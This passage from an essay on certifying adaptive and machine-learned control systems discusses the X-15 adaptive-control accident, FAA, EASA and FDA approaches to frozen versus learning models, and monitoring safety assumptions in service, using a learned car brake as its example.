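NASA's *Michael J. Adams* describes what followed. The aircraft drifted off its heading while controllers, who had no heading display, told Adams he was in "real good shape". It then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet and still had a good chance of landing, but the MH-96 then began a large oscillation and did not reduce its gain as the air thickened. The control surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up within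 17 seconds, and Adams was killed.

The accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and concluded that the adaptive system had caused the break-up. In a later analysis, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr agree about the break-up but put more weight on the organisation. Managers had not required tests of experimental equipment in flight conditions, and they believe the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They add that the system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

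*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident cannot show that adaptive systems are more dangerous than fixed ones, but this one does show how little 64 earlier flights could establish about a system whose behaviour depended on an unusual combination of events. Orr told NASA that a classical mathematical technique explains the oscillation, and that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it. Engineers could use that technique because the MH-96 adjusted only one gain for each axis, whereas a braking network that learned in service might adjust 23,000 parameters.

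### What regulators allow in 2026

Aviation regulators accept frozen models in principle and treat learning in service as a research problem. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls frozen models "learned AI" and components that learn in service "learning AI". A designer may collect data in service and train a new version of a learned system, but has to assure each version before using it. If operating conditions move outside the range the designer first considered, the FAA would handle this through its existing programme for monitoring aircraft in service.

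Nobody can approve every version of a learning system in this way, so the FAA says assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It suggests this may require new regulations, such as requirements for continuous monitoring or repeated certification. According to the blog article *Static vs. Dynamic*, the agency expects this work to stay in a discovery phase for more than three years.

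EASA's 2024 concept paper likewise covers models that developers freeze before approval and leaves out learning in operation. The proposed third edition covers reinforcement learning but could still leave out learning in operation, because developers can freeze a network trained by trial and error before it enters service.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers more freedom to make changes. A manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance is nonbinding,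 as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes, and plans are optional.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, describes a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The retrained version is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Changing the dose of the imaging drug would require a new application because the plan does not cover it.

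FDA (2024) recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original, which protects against gradual decline. Otherwise a device that detects 95% of cancers could lose one percentage point in each of five updates and end at 90%, even if every update passed a test allowing a one-point loss. If a version fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must not release that version.

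The FDA does not rule out automatic changes or changes that differ between hospitals, but it suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. In principle, this could allow some learning in service.

A change control plan for the learned brake could still miss the rear-end collision. If the plan required less late braking without an increase in false activations, the new network would pass, because early braking for a real lorry is neither late nor false. The plan would need another criterion, such as a limit on how much earlier or harder the new version brakes than the old one in the same recorded situations, and the developers would think of this only if they had considered the drivers behind.

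### Watching the assumptions

Leveson recommends continuing to check the assumptions behind an analysis after the system enters service. In the *STPA Handbook*, she and Thomas advise analysts to record each assumption and choose a warning sign that would show it was becoming less true. For the brake, one assumption is that drivers usually brake before the software does, and the warning sign is a rise in the share of stops that the software begins. The team should also decide in advance which events call for a new analysis, such as any release that changes when the car brakes.

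Monitoring matters even if a system is never retrained, because organisations change too. Summarising Leveson's view, Dietterich lists budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances that people have to detect and correct, and says systems tend to drift towards the edge of safety.

Safety performance indicators quantify such checks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as checks, made while the system is running, on the lesser claims that support a critical one. For example, the critical claim that a car will not hit pedestrians might be supported by the lesser claim that it stays at least one metre away from them. If only one car often breaks this limit, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument may be wrong.

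These indicators give results much sooner than crash counts. Suppose cars in a fleet brake hard with another vehicle close behind once every 1,000 miles. A fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives about 550,000 miles a day, would record about 550 of these events daily, so if a new release doubled the rate, the company could see it within a day. But an indicator helps only if it measures the right thing. One based on the distance to obstacles ahead would make the retrained brake look like an improvement.

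Dietterich goes further and proposes treating safety as continual redesign. He argues that engineered systems are robust against the hazards their designers knew about but fragile against new ones, partly because designers cut cost and weight until little margin remains. He wants systems to be "poised to adapt", a phrase from the safety researcher David Woods. Developers would stay ready to reopen any part of the design process, so they could revisit an earlier decision instead of only patching the latest version. After the rear-end collisions, for example, the team could reconsider whether a network should control the brakes directly or only detect obstacles for a written rule. The aim is sensible, but Dietterich only outlines it, without a worked method or evidence that it reduces accidents.

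### Freezing or adapting

Roads and hospitals are open environments, where new kinds of vehicle and disease appear even within the domain a system was designed for. A model that never changes will handle some of them badly, so the National Academies regard continual retraining on novelties, which they call an "outer loop", as a requirement for such systems. The argument for freezing a model is that engineers can test and approve it only if it stays the same for long enough. The FAA also warns that a system that learns in operation may pick up inaccurate or unrepresentative information and become less safe.

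These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The Academies' outer loop can run entirely through updates that people test and approve, so it allows a model to be frozen between releases, though not forever. Learning in service has a clear advantage only when people can't update the system quickly enough, or when each machine needs different adjustments, such as a brake that adapts to wear in its own pads.

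In such cases, engineers can limit the adaptation to something they can analyse. NASA took this approach with its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional controller with fixed gains steers the rocket, and a simple adaptive part adjusts the controller's response. In 2013, NASA tested the software by flying an F/A-18 jet through more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) reports that the field had already moved towards designs that engineers can analyse for stability, after hard lessons about trading stability for performance.

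A car could do something similar with the written braking rule by estimating only the road's grip. If the estimate can range from 4 to 8 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s ranges from 2.70 to 1.45 seconds, and engineers can analyse that whole range before release. The remaining danger is that the car estimates grip wrongly, which is a much smaller problem than having a network that could learn anything.

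How quickly developers should update a frozen model depends on how much harm novelties cause while people wait for an update, and how much harm defects in a hurried update would cause. If a new kind of scooter leads to one injury a week and full testing takes eight weeks, eight people are injured during the wait. Releasing the update after one week means one injury, plus a 10% chance of a defect that injures 50 people before anyone corrects it. The expected total is six injuries, so hurrying is slightly better. If the chance of a defect is 20%, the expected total is 11 and waiting is better. Companies could estimate both kinds of harm from their own records of novelties, releases and recalls.

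The best evidence about a single update would come from giving it to a random half of the fleet. Comparing crash counts alone would take too long. At Waymo's past rate of front-to-rear injury crashes, each half would have to drive about 240 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. That would take the fleet almost two and a half years at its mid-2026 pace. The comparison would therefore have to rely mainly on indicators such as hard braking with a car close behind.

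To test learning in service without exposing anyone to it, developers could let a copy of the network learn in each car while the frozen version drove. The copy would have no control over the brakes. Every day, the developers would run it through the same dangerous scenarios and record which new situations it had learned to handle and which old tests it had begun to fail. The case for learning in service would be much stronger if the copies kept passing the old tests for many months and learned to handle new situations long before the approved updates did.
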